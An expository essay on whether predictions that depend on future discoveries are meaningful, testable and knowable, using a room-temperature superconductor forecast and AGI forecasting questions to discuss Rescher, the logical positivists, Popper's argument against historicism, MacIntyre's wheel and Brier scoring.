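# Predictions That Rest on Discoveries Not Yet Made

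## Predictions that depend on discoveries not yet made

Some predictions can come true only if someone discovers something new. A forecast that doctors will be able to cure Alzheimer's disease by 2045, for example, depends on a treatment that nobody can now describe, and perhaps on an understanding of the disease that nobody now has. Astronomers, by contrast, can date the next solar eclipse using laws and measurements they already have. Governments, investors and research funders act on forecasts that depend on future discoveries, and philosophers have disputed since the middle of the twentieth century whether anyone is entitled to make them.

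Such a forecast can depend on something unknown in two ways. It may require a *missing ingredient*, a discovery or method that nobody yet has and without which, as far as anyone can tell, the predicted result will not happen. Or it may require continued growth in an *unexplained capability*, something a system reliably does although no accepted theory explains why it can or at what point it will stop improving.

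### A room-temperature superconductor by 2040

Consider the forecast that "a material that superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure will be demonstrated by the end of 2040".

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance and repels magnetic fields when it gets colder than a certain point, its critical temperature. *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists* (Hiroi, 2026) calls this temperature the most important parameter in the subject. Inside a superconductor, electrons form pairs that move as a coordinated whole. In conventional superconductors, the ones physicists understand, vibrations of the crystal hold the pairs together. BCS theory, named after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, describes this process. The theory is well established, and calculations that build on it agree reasonably well with experiment,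 according to *The path to room-temperature superconductivity* (Prasankumar, Julian and colleagues, 2026).

No known material superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reports the record at ordinary pressure, 151 kelvins (−122 °C), reached by squeezing a mercury-based compound and then abruptly releasing the pressure at very low temperature. That is about 140 degrees short of room temperature, according to *Researchers reach superconductivity at ambient pressure, record high temperature* (Tom's Hardware). The gap may already have closed at much higher pressure. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports superconductivity at up to 298 kelvins (25 °C) under roughly two million times atmospheric pressure.

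The record-holding compound is a cuprate, one of a class of copper-oxide ceramics in which Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found high-temperature superconductivity in 1986. *Roadmap on Nanoscale Superconductivity for Quantum Technologies* (2026) still describes the mechanism as debated. Members of the team that set the record told Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, that they would now like to understand better why their compound's critical temperature is so high.

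Physicists have theories of cuprates, but none that most physicists accept. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, sorts the candidates into three schools and finds problems with each.

- One school holds that magnetic fluctuations bind the electrons, much as crystal vibrations do in conventional superconductors. Anthony Leggett objected that these fluctuations come from the same electrons that pair up, so the glue ought to weaken as more pairs form.
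- Another school derives pairing from the electrons' mutual repulsion alone. Theorists have a clear picture of how this could work only when the repulsion is weak, and in cuprates it is not.
- The school of Philip Anderson credits superexchange, a magnetic coupling that draws electrons of opposite spin onto neighbouring sites. An experiment of 2022 supports it, since the density of pairs in one cuprate varied from place to place much as the theory would lead one to expect. Bathinda doubts, though, that superexchange could also explain the other families of superconductor that behave so much like cuprates.

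Experiments also show a regularity that neither repulsion nor superexchange, as theorists now formulate them, explains. In cuprates on one side of the best chemical composition, part of the resistance above the critical temperature rises in direct proportion to the temperature, and the larger that part is, the higher the critical temperature. Bathinda would count the problem as solved only when a theory yields this relation and also explains why superconductivity is most robust near one particular composition.

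The literature as a whole looks just as unsettled. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026), Cheng, He and colleagues had a language model score highly cited papers on superconductivity for their support of nine candidate mechanisms. They found 5,446 papers that supported at least one mechanism, and these papers gave some support to 1.79 mechanisms on average. The count is a rough gauge because it includes papers on conventional superconductors, about which little is still disputed, as well as cuprates. But physicists are evidently still working out which features of cuprates belong in the explanation. McRae's *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (October 2026) reported evidence that the "pseudogap", a partial gap in the electrons' energy levels, may compete with superconductivity rather than foster it.

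The 2040 forecast could come true in at least two ways. Someone might get a cuprate, or a relative of one, to superconduct at room temperature. That would require a missing ingredient (the right compound, or the right way of treating it) and the further growth of an unexplained capability, since without an accepted theory nobody can tell whether 151 kelvins is close to the limit or far below it. Or someone might find a conventional superconductor that works at room temperature. A theory of these superconductors exists, but Prasankumar and colleagues complain that most of the promising compounds theorists predict cannot be made in a laboratory. The ingredient is still missing, but chemists have a fair idea of what it would look like.

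Someone who predicts that an AI system will run a whole research programme without human help by 2035 may be counting on a training method that nobody has invented, or on present systems continuing to gain abilities that no accepted theory explains.

### How much detail a prediction can have

A forecaster who expects a room-temperature superconductor can predict it in more or less detail. The most cautious prediction is only that some unspecified material will superconduct at room temperature by 2040.

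A bolder forecaster also names the kind of method that will produce the result. Slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, list four ways of raising the record temperature for superconductivity: adjusting the composition of a known compound, finding a new family of compounds, squeezing a known compound, and preserving the squeezed state after the pressure is released. The physicist Neil Ashcroft made this kind of forecast in 1968, when he argued from BCS theory that hydrogen under pressure would superconduct at high temperatures. Experimenters have since seen superconductivity at about 250 kelvins in hydrogen-rich compounds under enormous pressure.

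A forecaster can also name the discovery itself. *Prediction of high-temperature ambient-pressure superconductivity in hexagonal boron-rich clathrates* (2025) reports that CaB8C, a cage-like crystal of boron and carbon with calcium inside, should superconduct below 77.1 kelvins at ordinary pressure. The most detailed forecast would also explain what holds the electrons together in that material and why the heat of an ordinary room doesn't break them apart. Nobody could explain this for a cuprate without first settling the argument among Bathinda's three schools.

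The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made the most important distinction on this scale. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) writes that there is no inherent problem in predicting that a certain discovery will be made, but that nobody can fathom its nature beforehand. An *occurrence prediction* is a prediction that some discovery will be made, or some result achieved, without stating what the discovery is. A *content prediction* is a prediction of what a future discovery will say, or of how a future invention will work. The 2040 forecast is an occurrence prediction, the CaB8C forecast is a content prediction, and Ashcroft's falls somewhere between the two.

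Rescher draws the line there because anyone who could predict a discovery in full detail would already have made it. He adds that major discoveries often use concepts that earlier scientists did not have, so Newton could not have understood quantum physics, let alone predicted it. For the same reason, we cannot foresee the questions that future scientists will ask or the answers they will find. Rescher concludes that human affairs must be unpredictable to the same extent, because people act on what they think they know.

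CaB8C is a weak counterexample to Rescher's argument, even though the prediction includes a chemical formula. Rescher confines his ban on detailed prediction to fields "where innovation is preeminently conceptual", and the theorists who arrived at CaB8C already had every concept they needed. They had, in effect, made the discovery on paper, though we don't yet know whether anyone can produce the crystal or whether it behaves as calculated. Rescher's argument applies better to the theory of cuprates, which may well need an idea that no physicist has had.

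He is less convincing when he claims that more important innovations must be less predictable because unpredictability is part of what makes them important. That may be true of theoretical upheavals, but a room-temperature superconductor would matter mainly for its uses, and physicists have been hoping for one for a century.

### The price of detail

Rescher states as a general rule that, other things being equal, the more informative a forecast is, the less secure it is. His example is an observer who estimates a tree's height at around 25 feet. The observer is quite sure that the height is 25 feet give or take 5, virtually certain that it is 25 feet give or take 10, and completely sure that it is between 1 inch and 100 yards.

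The rule has a strict version in probability theory. If forecast A can come true only if forecast B does, then A cannot be more probable than B (P(A) ≤ P(B)). For example, "a cuprate will superconduct at room temperature and ordinary pressure by 2040" cannot be more probable than "some material will superconduct at room temperature and ordinary pressure by 2040". The deadline and the physical conditions count as detail too. Without the words "and ordinary pressure", the second forecast may already have come true, if the result of Song and colleagues holds up.

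An occurrence prediction can deserve some weight even when every content prediction that would make it true is a bad bet. Suppose there were twenty independent routes to a room-temperature superconductor, each with a 1 per cent chance of success by 2040. A bet on any particular route would almost certainly lose, but the chance that at least one route succeeds would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

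The rule applies only when one forecast includes the other. The CaB8C prediction is far more detailed than the 2040 forecast, but it may be more probable because it requires a much lower temperature. A vague forecast is safer than its detailed versions, but it isn't necessarily safe. The observer can be certain that the tree is under 100 yards high because people know a good deal about trees, but nobody knows as much about what remains to be found. Rescher himself points out that geologists can estimate the undiscovered gold in the earth because they know how big the earth is, whereas nobody can measure the undiscovered part of knowledge this way.

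### Four questions that people run together

Disputes about such forecasts tend to slide between four questions, and an answer to one of them often passes for an answer to another.

A prediction is meaningful only if some course of events would make it true and some other course would make it false. Forecasters usually ensure this with a *resolution criterion*, a stated test and deadline by which they will judge the forecast. The word "demonstrated" in the 2040 forecast needs one, as the 151-kelvin result shows. Science News (2026) considered the finding credible but cautioned that the study had not confirmed zero resistance, the definitive test. The superconducting state lasted at least three days at 77 kelvins but degraded when the sample warmed up. Deng and colleagues also saw a hint of superconductivity at 172 kelvins in one sample but could not reproduce it. If something similar happened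 at room temperature in 2039, forecasters who had agreed on the wording could still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

Whether anyone can *know* that the prediction will come true is a separate question. According to Colin McGinn's *Knowledge and Time*, the common opinion is that nobody knows the future, although people can form reasonable beliefs about it. Di Nucci (2012) argues in *Knowing Future Contingents* that we do know some of it. Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge is also part of this dispute. Even if the sceptics are right, it doesn't follow that the 2040 forecast has no content or that all guesses about it are equally good.

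That depends on whether evidence can bear on the forecast, and here some does. Prasankumar and colleagues argue that no physical law stands in the way, and they cite recent theoretical work that puts the upper limit on critical temperatures near 1,000 kelvins. A fund managed by Intellectual Ventures sponsored their paper, which also lists patents and patent applications on superconductors, so they have an interest in optimism, though their point about physical law does not depend on that interest. But the record critical temperature at ordinary pressure did not rise between 1993 and 2026, and experimenters have yet to demonstrate predicted compounds such as Mg2IrH6. This evidence does not settle the matter. The absence of a law forbidding such a material is a reason to think it possible, but not a reason to think that somebody is likely to find it by 2040.

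Whether the prediction can guide action depends on who is acting. A research funder can use a prediction only that a discovery will occur, because a modest chance of a very valuable result may justify paying for a search. Funders do respond to such prospects. Prasankumar and colleagues attribute a shift of government money away from the field to the long stall in the record. An engineer planning a power grid for 2041 would be foolish to leave out ordinary cables because of the same forecast. A chemist deciding what to put in the furnace cannot use the forecast, since it does not specify which elements to mix.

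## Whether such a prediction says anything

A critic may complain that the 2040 forecast of a room-temperature superconductor is empty, and that it expresses a hope rather than a claim, because the forecaster cannot name the material, the method or the physics.

The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, had one of the strictest standards for whether a statement means anything. Schlick's slogan for it, in *Meaning and verification*, was that the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification. A. J. Ayer brought the doctrine to English readers in *Language, Truth, and Logic* (Ayer, 1952; first published in 1936). He counts a sentence as factually significant to someone only if that person knows which observations would lead them to accept or reject it.

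The 2040 forecast passes this test because physicists know how to measure electrical resistance and the repulsion of magnetic fields, and they would use the same instruments whatever held the electrons together. It also doesn't matter that the event lies in the future. Schlick recalls that when someone asked how to verify a statement about a future event, the reply was "by waiting for it to happen".

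It also does not matter whether anyone can carry out the check yet. Ayer's example is the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take him there, but he knew what he would look for. Schlick goes further, holding that the claim would have meaning even if the laws of nature ruled out the journey. By that standard, a forecast of a perpetual motion machine is also meaningful, though false, so passing the positivists' test does little to recommend a prediction.

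Some forecasts say nothing because nobody has settled what would make them true. Schlick imagines a friend who asks to visit a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. The words are familiar and the grammar is fine, but nobody has laid down a rule for multiplying blueness, so nobody could tell whether they had arrived. A forecast of machines "ten times as intelligent as people" has the same defect. Schlick insists that the speaker has to stipulate what such a phrase means, and that research cannot uncover a meaning it had all along.

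### Existence claims and deadlines

Karl Popper, the philosopher people usually cite against untestable claims, proposed *falsifiability* as a test of whether a theory belongs to empirical science, not of whether it has meaning. To pass, a theory must be capable of conflicting with some conceivable observation. A theory that fails may still be meaningful and important, and Popper thought nearly all scientific theories began as myths. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) dismisses the problem of meaning as a pseudo-problem and complains that the Vienna positivists misread him as proposing a rival solution to it.

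So the critic cannot use Popper to show that a forecast is meaningless, but can still ask whether it is falsifiable, which depends on how the forecaster words it.

| Claim | What would show it to be true | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| A material that superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure exists | One working specimen | Nothing, because there is always another material to try |
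| No such material exists | Nothing, for the same reason | One working specimen |
| Someone will publicly demonstrate such a material by the end of 2040 | One public demonstration before the deadline | A check of the public record in 2041 that finds none |

The bare existence claim is what Popper called a strictly existential statement, one with no limits of place or time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". Failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. A deadline solves this by making the search finite. The word "publicly" also matters, because without it, refuting the prediction would require ruling out a success in a secret laboratory.

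The sceptic's sweeping denial counts as scientific and the optimist's claim does not, which may seem perverse. Popper defended this result with a deliberately silly example, quoted at length in the online forum thread *Karl Popper* (Pelle, 2019). Suppose someone claims that there is a sequence of Latin couplets that makes the Devil appear if a person pronounces it in the right way at the right time and place. One success would verify the claim, but no number of failures could refute it. Some of Popper's positivist friends called it an empirical claim that happened to be false, and he asked what empirical grounds they could have for thinking it false.

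He added that in a large enough universe such a claim is almost certain to be true, at least on the theories of probability he was attacking. This part of the argument is weaker, because a vast universe helps only if each place in it offers some chance of success. If the laws of nature rule out the spell, it will fail everywhere. But the point is a useful warning about forecasts with no deadline. Someone can be nearly certain that a discovery will happen eventually while thinking it very unlikely in any given year. If a discovery has a constant 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens is about 63 per cent within a century and over 99 per cent within five centuries.

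Popper did allow existence claims into science when they were attached to a theory. Chemists had looked in vain for element 72 until Niels Bohr deduced some of its properties, so they knew what sort of substance to look for. They found it in 1923 and named it hafnium. A deadline also makes an existence claim testable, but it doesn't help anyone search. If 2040 passes without a demonstration, the forecast has failed, but the material may still exist.

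### Referring to something nobody can describe

A forecaster can refer to a thing without knowing what it is like inside. *Descriptively introduced names* recounts how the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unseen planet was pulling on it. He named that planet "Neptune" before anyone had identified it through a telescope. In a similar made-up case, the philosopher Gareth Evans gave the name "Julius" to whoever invented the zipper. Anyone can wonder whether Julius was rich without knowing who Julius was.

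The 2040 forecast does much the same with a description such as "whatever carries current without loss at 20 °C and ordinary pressure". The description specifies what the material must do but not what it is made of, so people can understand it today and later apply it to a compound that nobody has yet imagined.

Such a description can describe something that doesn't exist. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, which came to be known as Vulcan. No such planet existed, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. A forecast that astronomers would find Vulcan by 1900 would have been meaningful but false.

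A prediction is harder to judge when a discovery fits the description but is not what the forecaster had in mind. Physicists already know of some materials that are not superconductors but carry current along their edges with almost no loss at very low temperatures. If someone found one that did this at room temperature, an engineer might be delighted, but a physicist might deny that the forecast had come true. The forecaster can avoid this dispute by adding that the material must also repel magnetic fields.

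Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do, is much harder to define. People describe it by its function but disagree about what that function is. In January 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question titled *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*. The question defined AGI as a single system that could hold a typed conversation well enough to pass for a human by the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well in the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn a particular Atari game.

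The same question is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A separate question about the "first general AI system", which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system* copies, sets harder tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose the machine. On Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026, the forecasters' dates were August 2028 for the easier tests and October 2032 for the harder ones, so the choice of definition changed the forecast by about four years.

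The new title didn't change the question's tests, so every forecast already on the site still meant the same thing. But anyone who had quoted the date as the arrival of AGI had actually quoted the date of something less. It was right to change the title rather than the tests, because people had already answered the question.

The trouble began when people assumed that only a generally intelligent machine could pass tests like these. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that for decades people thought it was nearly impossible for a machine to pass the Turing test, which is based on typed conversation. It adds that a program can beat the world chess champion and yet be unable to play checkers. A machine can have one ability without others that accompany it in people, and researchers learned which abilities can be separated this way partly by building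 the machines.

The stronger tests may disappoint in the same way. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market, has stood at 76 per cent for "yes". The figure is weak evidence because so few people took part, but the worry is reasonable. A superconductor forecast is less likely to have this problem, because zero resistance is most of what people want from a superconductor, whereas solving pronoun puzzles is not why people want an AGI.

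### The dormitive virtue

The forecast explains nothing, as a critic may object, but that is a different fault from lacking a meaning or a test. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power of causing sleep, and they applaud him.

The doctor's answer, that opium causes sleep because it has a power of causing sleep, is worthless as an explanation, since it repeats the question in grander words. But someone who believes it will expect opium to work on the next patient too, and will expect a harmless pill of the same size and colour not to. Both predictions could turn out wrong. The answer supports a good forecast, although it doesn't show when the drug might stop working.

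The opposite fault, explaining every possible outcome, is just as common. Popper complained that the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain any behaviour. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who risks his life to save the child both suffer from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Adler's theory has a mechanism, which the doctor's answer lacks, but nobody could use it to predict whether a given man would drown the child or save it.

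A forecaster who expects a superconductor by 2040 only because chemists keep finding new materials is like Molière's doctor, who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The reasoning is thin, and there may be good reasons to give the forecast a low probability, but it still makes a claim about what will happen by 2040.

### Sea battles and single events

An older puzzle is whether a statement about an undecided future is true or false when someone makes it. Aristotle's example was a sea battle that may take place tomorrow. If it is already true today that the battle will happen, it seems that nobody can prevent it, and if it is already false, it seems that nobody can bring it about. On a common reading, Aristotle concluded that the statement is not yet true or false. Other philosophers reply that the statement may be true today without anything forcing the admirals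 to fight.

Forecasters don't need to resolve this dispute, because both sides agree that by that evening it will be settled whether the battle took place. Someone who writes down a probability in 2026 and checks it against the public record in 2041 gets the same score whichever side is right.

That probability is harder to interpret. Someone who says a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads may mean that about half of a long run of tosses would come up heads. But the years to 2040 will happen only once, so a "25 per cent chance" of a room-temperature superconductor by then cannot be a frequency in repeated trials.

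Popper answered that a probability can be a propensity, a physical tendency of a particular set-up to produce a result, and *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper 1996) has a section on single events. This works well for a radioactive atom. But the set-up for a discovery would include every relevant laboratory, budget and idea in the world, and nobody can measure its tendency to produce the discovery.

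The more practical reading is that the number expresses a degree of belief. A forecaster who gives 25 per cent would regard £25 as a fair price for a bet that pays £100 if the discovery happens and nothing otherwise. Popper rejected subjective accounts of probability, and on its own this one does make the forecast merely a report about the forecaster. Scoring connects the forecast to the world by comparing it with what happens. Some philosophers add that nobody can assign such a number when the possibilities cannot be listed, but a number can still be scored even if the way it was chosen is open to that objection.

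### Scoring a forecast

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most familiar score in 1950. In its usual form for a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.25 scores 0.25², or 0.0625, if the event doesn't happen, and 0.75², or 0.5625, if it does. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

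Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q.

A single score, though, is very weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose Ann gives the 2040 forecast a probability of 0.25 and Ben gives it 0.10. If no superconductor turns up, Ben's score of 0.01 beats Ann's 0.0625. But Ben thought this result was 90 per cent likely and Ann thought it was 75 per cent likely, so it favours Ben's number by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. By Ann's own estimate, Ben had a 75 per cent chance of getting the better score.

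If they give the same two probabilities to each of twenty unrelated discoveries and none of them happens, the ratio rises to 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1. By Ann's probabilities, the chance of that outcome was only 0.3 per cent.

With many forecasts, one can also check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 25 per cent chance, about a quarter of them occur. Forecasters can be equally well calibrated but differ in skill. If twenty-five of a hundred questions turn out "yes", someone who answers 25 per cent to every one is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.1875. Someone else might give 10 per cent to fifty of the questions, of which five turn out "yes", and 40 per cent to the other fifty, of which twenty do. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.165,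 because they could partly tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

Forecasters of major discoveries rarely build up a record like this. The questions are few and take decades to settle, and one event, such as a long recession, can make many of the forecasts wrong at once. Good scores from forecasting next month's elections are some evidence that a person is careful with probabilities, but poor evidence of their judgment about physics in 2040.

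### Forecasts that really are empty

Critics are right about some of these predictions. The prediction that someone will find a room-temperature superconductor "one day" is meaningful, and perhaps true, but no outcome could count against it. The same is true when a forecaster sets a deadline and postpones it each time it arrives.

Other forecasters give a date but don't say how to test the prediction. "AI will have transformed science by 2035" could describe almost any future, because "transformed" is left undefined. Popper called it a soothsayer's trick to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail.

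The most tempting way to make such a prediction is to leave the test until afterwards. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* came close to this. It cited Metaculus's question about weakly general AI, but it was to resolve "yes" if industry experts agreed, in retrospect, that such a system had arrived. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that such experts are biased and that the market needed a definition people could test. Manifold's *AGI When?* describes its criteria as still in draft and open to updates that "better match the spirit of the question". The intention may be good, but traders cannot know what they are betting on if the question's meaning becomes clear only as the machines arrive.

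A prediction can leave room for judgment without making the same mistake. Popper compared accepting an observation in science to a jury's verdict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Jurors have to decide and may be wrong, but they follow rules set before the trial. Metaculus similarly arranged for disputes over its AGI question to be settled by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The weakness is that the author picks the experts. Still, the panel has a fixed size and a voting rule, whereas the 2025 market, which referred to the same question, required only agreement among "industry experts".

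## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper thought that nobody is in a position to make a forecast that depends on how knowledge will grow, even if the forecast has a clear meaning, a deadline and a test. He aimed his argument at Marxists rather than at people who forecast inventions, but if it is sound, it counts against both.

Popper's target was *historicism*, his name for the view that the main aim of social science is to predict history by finding the laws, rhythms or trends that underlie events. One of his main examples was Karl Marx, who expected capitalism to give way to socialism as feudalism had given way to capitalism. Popper worked on *The Poverty of Historicism* from the 1930s, but he later admitted that the main text had shown only that historicism was a fruitless method and had not proved it false. He added what he considered a refutation in a preface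 dated July 1957, which also opens the Spanish translation, *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972).

### The argument in five steps

The refutation runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, on which to base historical predictions.
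5. So historicists have misconceived their main aim, and historicism collapses.

Few people would deny that knowledge influences history, and Popper remarks that even those who regard ideas as a by-product of material conditions have to accept it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births. According to McDonough, Marx had a stranger problem because his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read them, learn where their system was weak, and make reforms that helped to prevent the revolution he had predicted.

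McDonough also notices that Popper begins with human knowledge in general but then claims only that *scientific* knowledge is unpredictable. McDonough concludes that the argument defeats Marx, who claimed to have a science of history, but not Oswald Spengler, who relied on intuition about how civilisations rise and decline. This limit hardly matters for forecasts of inventions, which depend mostly on scientific or technical knowledge.

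A more serious gap in the argument is that knowledge could strongly influence history without making it wholly unpredictable. The weather strongly influences a harvest, but a farmer who has just sown wheat can still predict that the field won't produce potatoes. Popper saw the problem and immediately narrowed his conclusion. He wrote that he had refuted the possibility of predicting historical events only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists, for example, can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions.

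This concession matters to anyone who agrees with Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, that additions to scientific knowledge should have to pass tests of prediction. Social scientists could never meet that standard if nobody could predict anything about society. Popper allows them conditional predictions and rules out only the unconditional timetable. Even so, the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse replied in *Historical Laws* that it was too early to announce the collapse of historicism. He also complained that Popper had described historicism selectively, which made it easier to link with totalitarianism.

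### The short defence

Popper's argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge. His short defence is that, if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, which quotes the preface in English, gives the example that if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would have been part of what people knew in 1957 rather than a future discovery.

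Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 paper whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid, and the short defence is easy to attack. David Gordon objects in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* that this defence is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things that people will know later and do not know now, so nobody can know them now. Gordon compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know the answers to some of the exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions, and Popper's definition doesn't show that people will ever learn something that nobody can foresee today.

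Popper has a partial answer, since he said only that *if* knowledge grows, nobody can anticipate the new part. But his conclusion about history also requires that knowledge will in fact go on growing in ways that matter. That premise can come from experience but not from logic, and Gordon himself would bet on it, because the past is full of discoveries that nobody expected.

The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against some of his critics in 2004, but found that the argument rests on a weak form of historicism. It does contain something of the kind, because anyone who warns that unknown discoveries will upset our forecasts is predicting that there will be discoveries. That is an occurrence prediction, so Popper cannot use the argument against historicists and also rule out all occurrence predictions.

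The short defence also blurs the difference between having an idea and knowing that it is true. In 1964 the physicist Peter Higgs pointed out that a theory of how particles get their mass implied a particle that nobody had seen. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found it in 2012. Nobody knew in 1964 that the particle existed, but Higgs had anticipated in some detail what physicists would know 48 years later.

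Popper could hardly object to this, since he thought scientists make progress by proposing bold conjectures and trying to refute them. He could reply that Higgs made his conjecture in 1964, even though it wasn't confirmed until 2012. But then the limit applies only to ideas that nobody has had yet, and scientists can still predict that an idea they already have will turn out to be right.

### MacIntyre's wheel

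The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre turned the short defence into a story in *After Virtue* (1981), and credited Popper with the idea. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that it makes no sense to speak of predicting a radically new concept, because the forecaster would have to use the concept to state the prediction.

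The story is persuasive partly because a wheel is so simple that someone who can describe its parts and how they fit together has done most of the inventing. That isn't true of more complicated devices. Gordon mentions a common reply to Popper, that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make one. They knew that it would show moving pictures of distant events, and that was enough for the prediction to be about television.

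MacIntyre's forecaster could similarly have predicted that within ten years someone would find a way for one person to move a load that then took five. The prediction would come true if somebody invented the wheel or trained an ox, and the forecaster would have invented nothing. MacIntyre could fairly answer that this is not a prediction of the wheel, but it is still a prediction about a future invention, and it might have been useful to someone planning to build with large stones.

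Philosophers had begun to distinguish kinds of prediction before MacIntyre wrote. Macdonald (1995), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, credits Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger with a 1975 defence of social prediction that emphasises the type of future knowledge involved. MacIntyre's story, like Rescher's argument, limits only content prediction.

### Predicting one's own results

Popper did not regard the short defence as a proof. He published a longer argument in 1950, became dissatisfied with it, and wrote an improved version that finally appeared in *The Open Universe* in 1982. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

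Suppose someone asks a machine programmed with every law of nature to predict, at noon, its own state at one o'clock. The machine needs time to get a complete description of its state at noon and then to calculate, and whatever it records along the way changes the state it is supposed to describe. Popper argues that it can't complete the answer before one o'clock, so the result is not a prediction but a *retrodiction*, a calculation of something that has already happened. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has a similar problem with his autobiography. He spends a year writing about the first day of his life, so he falls further behind as he writes.

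The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, thought it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He had long since rejected Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that a sufficiently powerful mind could calculate the whole future of the universe, for the similar reason that nothing smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information.

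But a forecaster rarely needs certainty or a complete description. Suppose a computer will take until Friday to work out a digit of pi that nobody has calculated before. On Monday its owners can predict that they will know the digit by Friday, and they can give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10 per cent chance. They can't say which digit it will be unless they find a quicker method, which would give them the result early. Popper's proof does not rule out their prediction that the result will arrive.

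Popper also tried to rule out some other ways around the limit. One is to predict only the marks on the page of a future scientific article, such as the shapes of its letters, without understanding them. He answered that anyone who could predict the marks could write them down today, and they could then start to have their effects immediately.

One could instead try to predict which existing theories other people will come to accept. Popper replied that such a forecast may influence the people it is about. He called this the Oedipus effect, after the Greek myth in which a prophecy helps to bring about what it foretells. The forecasters could keep the prediction secret, but they would then have to predict that they will keep it secret, which may depend on what they learn in the meantime.

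This reply is weaker because it shows only that some forecasts may affect the events they describe, while many have no significant effect on them. A physicist who predicted in 2000 that CERN would find the Higgs particle, and that other physicists would then accept its existence, did not cause the detectors to register one.

A prediction can also allow for new knowledge, whatever it turns out to be. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, a blogger who is arguing with Brett Hall predicts that Hall will either rebut the argument or publicly change his mind, because that is what followers of Popper's philosophy do. The blogger expects one of them to learn something before the reply arrives, but he doesn't need to know what. The prediction could have been wrong, since Hall could have ignored him.

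### Predictors on the outside

Popper extended his proof from single predictors to groups. Forecasters in a society who study one another make up one large predictor, so the same difficulty applies to them. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. The proof doesn't apply to an outsider who studies the society without influencing it.

Something close to this has happened on a small scale. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of encryption in which people can publish the key for locking messages and keep only the unlocking key secret. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. In 1974, one of Cocks's colleagues could have predicted in full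 mathematical detail what academic researchers might soon discover.

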